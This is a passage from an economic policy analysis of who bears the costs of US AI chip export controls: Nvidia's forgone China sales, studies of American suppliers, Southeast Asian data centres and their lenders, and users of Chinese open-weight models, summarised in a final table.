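The $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold under the controls is a poor guide to what it could have sold without them. A rough estimate of those sales can start from the $102 billion that China's largest cloud companies are projected to invest in 2026. If they spent half of it on AI chips (an invented share) and Nvidia kept 90 per cent of the market, it would sell them $46 billion of chips a year. That is about $11.5 billion a quarter, or a tenth of its present quarterly data-centre revenue.

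That figure is the gross loss. The net loss is smaller by whatever Nvidia earned from selling the same production capacity to someone else. For example, 100,000 H200s at the Chinese price of $27,000 would bring in $2.7 billion. The memory in them could supply 75,000 of the faster B200s, which would bring in the same revenue at $36,000 each. Buyers would probably pay that, because cloud companies can rent out Blackwell chips at high prices. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, or about $63,000 a year in constant use, before the cost of power, buildings and staff.

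The net loss is therefore probably a small part of the gross loss today, but it would grow if demand outside China weakened. By then many Chinese engineers may have moved their software to Huawei's chips, and Nvidia might not win them back even if the United States lifted the controls.

Some lost sales could not be replaced, because customers who could buy faster chips had little reason to want the H20. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, worth about $16 billion at the Chinese price, should not be counted as a cost of the American controls, because Beijing is keeping them out of China.

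Nvidia's China figures also leave out chips it sells to data centres elsewhere, which rent them to Chinese companies. IFP expected this rented compute to grow by 1.8 million H100e in 2027, about 8 per cent of the compute Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The November rule on rented chips could therefore put more of Nvidia's business at risk than the end of H200 sales did, unless other customers take the chips.

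### Studies of American suppliers

Nvidia's experience is unusual. The best study of earlier controls, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), found that American suppliers didn't replace the customers they lost. This Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report covers 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS put American companies' Chinese customers on its lists of restricted buyers, affecting 156 suppliers. The suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than a standard model of the stock market predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the whole group lost $130 billion.

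The researchers then compared the suppliers' accounts with those of companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no newly listed customers. The affected suppliers' revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks lent to them on tighter terms, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. They also dropped Chinese customers that BIS hadn't listed. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, puts the increase in ended relationships at 50 to 75 per cent. Over the following three years, the suppliers found no extra customers in the United States or allied countries to replace those they had lost.

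In a later paper on how mutual funds responded, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that share prices recovered after the $130 billion loss, which people often quote as though it were permanent. They offer two explanations. Funds may have sold in a hurry and pushed prices down until the selling stopped, in which case most of the loss was temporary. Or investors may now demand a higher return for holding shares exposed to export controls. Prices would then have to fall first so that they could rise faster afterwards, and the companies would face a lasting increase in the cost of raising money.

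The study covers listings, which cut off named customers, whereas the chip rules cover a whole country. Its sample also ends in 2022, when the chip rules had barely begun. It is good evidence of how controls affect suppliers in an ordinary market, but not of how they affect a company with more orders than it can fill.

Controls may also reduce companies' legal sales. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) studied American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. An estimate that counts only the banned sales would miss these losses.

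**Research spending.** Critics of the controls worry that lost revenue will reduce research and eventually shrink the lead. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock-market index of American and allied chip firms. Andreas Schumacher, its author, used managers' comments on earnings calls to identify which companies the controls had affected, then compared research spending in the two years before and after each round of controls.

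| Controls | Affected companies' research spending | Other companies' research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | Up about 30% | Up about 30% |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Up 68% | Up 27% |

Schumacher himself suggests that the AI boom may explain the favourable 2022 result. The controls cover the chips that AI data centres need, so the companies they hit were also gaining most from the boom, and their spending might have risen even more without the controls. The 2019 comparison is more useful because it came before the boom. Patent filings rose by 21 per cent at the affected companies and 12 per cent at the others, which supports the narrower conclusion that losing Huawei as a customer did not noticeably reduce research.

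The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include corporations, makes the case for large losses. Its report *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimated that American firms would lose about $77 billion of semiconductor sales in the first year after a complete break with China. Foreign competitors would gain most of it, with $21 billion going to firms in South Korea, $15 billion to the European Union, $14 billion to Taiwan, $12 billion to Japan and $9 billion to China. The estimate is for a hypothetical break across the whole industry, so it does not measure what the present AI chip rules cost.

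The five gains add up to $71 billion, so in the model, nearly all the lost American sales go to competitors. That assumption doesn't fit AI chips well, because the controls also restrict foreign suppliers, such as South Korean manufacturers, which can't legally sell China their best HBM. It does fit some earlier cases. Crosignani and colleagues found that non-American suppliers of listed Chinese firms earned more after the listings. They cite the Dutch company ASML, which sold Chinese firms more lithography machines until the Netherlands restricted the sales.

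Long argues that lower sales lead to less research and fewer jobs. Nvidia shows no sign of this. Its operating expenses, which include research, rose by 57 per cent in a year to $9.2 billion in the October quarter, and it returned three times that amount to shareholders. The argument is more plausible for companies that make ordinary chips or factory equipment, because they don't have other customers waiting to buy what they can't sell to China. Their losses won't be visible in studies that average them together with Nvidia.

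### Countries in between

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have spread the burden of the controls across most of the world. It put the United States and 18 close allies in a top tier with almost unrestricted access to advanced chips. China and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier, where BIS would refuse nearly all licences. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the five that now need licences under the November 2026 rule.

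A middle-tier country could import 790 million TPP of chips, or about 50,000 H100e, between 2025 and 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100e a year for each buyer did not count towards this cap. Companies that passed American security checks had separate, larger allowances, and a government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. Data centres with likely Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100e in the first ten months of 2026, seven times the two countries' combined basic caps for all three years.

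The November rule names only five countries and sets no cap, so its cost depends on how BIS handles each application. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, officials will consider how well each country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. Governments that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States. Malaysia and the other four must therefore pay for some of the enforcement, or their companies will wait longer for chips.

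The exemption for American buyers also shifts business to American companies, because a Malaysian cloud provider in Johor needs a licence that an American competitor there doesn't. The controls burden local chip designers too. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips for designers in the four Southeast Asian countries, as they do for Chinese designers.

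**Exposure to Chinese tenants.** The French bank Natixis has made the fullest estimate of how much Southeast Asia could lose. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* reports that 32 per cent of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a known Chinese owner or tenant. The share is more than 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand and about 15 per cent in Singapore. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the total would be 63 per cent. The estimate covers data centres in general, including some capacity that runs recommender systems or other work the rule allows, so even 32 per cent may overstate what the rule will stop.

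The region's operators have little room to absorb such a loss. Natixis cites a cost model in which the owner of a B200 cluster, bought mostly with borrowed money, must rent it out about 80 per cent of the time to cover its monthly costs. If rents fall by 7 per cent, that rises to 86 per cent. Losing a single large tenant could leave the cluster idle for months.

Rents have fallen by 7 per cent. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg report, says renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November. Ronit Jain, whose start-up Liquid Compute compiles the index, says Asian operators with Chinese customers have spare capacity and are trying to sell it to American buyers. He is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he benefits from attention to such price movements. The rule probably explains only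 part of the drop, because prices began to fall in October, before BIS announced it, and Nvidia was already limiting its partners' Chinese business. The rent is still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, which suggests that most owners will find other tenants. Customers elsewhere gain from the lower price.

Banks share the risk because they have provided $48 billion of syndicated loans, in which several banks lend together, for the region's data centres since 2023. Natixis attributes 31 per cent of this lending, or about $15 billion, to Southeast Asian banks and 19 per cent, or about $9 billion, to European ones. These figures are amounts lent, not expected losses.

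Malaysia has the most at stake. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the country's data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion and reports analysts' warnings of slower growth. NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*, citing the business newspaper The Edge Malaysia, reports that shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, and that an analyst said an earlier American chip rule had delayed new building contracts by six to seven months. If that was the AI Diffusion Rule, it delayed contracts even though it was never enforced.

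Natixis also says that deals in Japan are under review and that ByteDance's data centres in Finland could fall under the rule. Its estimates don't cover Brazil, the fifth country on the licence list.

### People who use Chinese open-weight models

Some people credit the controls for Chinese laboratories' open-weight models. They argue that Chinese developers learned to build efficient models because chips were scarce, and that the scarcity gave them a reason to share those models.

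Evidence from other industries suggests that cutting off supplies can encourage research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. It compares Chinese firms that imported restricted goods with firms whose goods narrowly escaped the rule. The restricted firms raised research spending by 49.1 per cent and patenting by 41.3 per cent. However, more patents don't necessarily mean better products, and none of those firms was training AI models.

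In AI, the evidence that scarcity spurs efficiency is mixed. DeepSeek's V3 beat the industry's efficiency trend, which fits the argument. But leading Chinese models show traces of banned Blackwell chips, as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* also reports, which suggests that some labs praised for managing without the best chips did have some. They may still have had too few, so this weakens the argument without refuting it. Scarcity probably added to a trend towards efficiency that also exists in the United States, but nobody has measured how much.

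The link between chip scarcity and publishing models is weaker still. A laboratory that can't serve all its users has a reason to let others run its model, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot have had to limit their services. But companies with plenty of chips publish models too, as Meta did with Llama 3.1-405B after training it with an enormous amount of compute. If scarcity matters, loosening the controls could lead Chinese laboratories to publish fewer of their models.

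A slowdown in Chinese releases would delay new models, but people could keep using the ones they have already downloaded. The six-month compute delay that ChinaTalk expects from the November rule would hold back the best Chinese models by about two months. At 15 points of progress a year on the ECI, users would have models about three points weaker than without the delay. If a release slipped by six months, as Moonshot's Kimi K4 may, the difference would be seven or eight points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini.

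Users can reduce that loss by switching to an open-weight model from another country or paying for a closed American one. The loss would fall mainly on users who can't switch, such as those who must keep their data on their own machines or can't afford the American models. Some governments would count the delay as a benefit, since open models that are good at hacking would also spread more slowly.

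### Who pays

The table covers only costs outside China. The two-month and six-month delays and the $46 billion are calculations from earlier figures, not published estimates.

| Who pays | How much | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Perhaps $46 billion a year in gross sales, but little net loss while chips are scarce | Low for the gross figure, which depends on an invented share. Moderate for the small net loss |
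| American suppliers of listed Chinese firms | $130 billion in market value at first, with a later recovery | High for the initial fall, low for how much of it lasted |
| American chip research | No visible cut | Moderate for the 2019 controls, low for 2022 because of the AI boom |
| Southeast Asian data-centre owners | About a third of capacity has Chinese links, and B300 rents are down 7 per cent | Moderate for the exposure, low for the eventual loss, which depends on licences |
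| Banks outside China | About $24 billion lent by Southeast Asian and European banks | Moderate for the lending. No estimate of losses |
| Malaysian data-centre builders | Nearly 20 per cent off two companies' shares in a day | High for the fall, low for how long it will last |
| Users of Chinese open-weight models | New models about two months later, or six for the worst-hit laboratory | Low, because both figures are forecasts |
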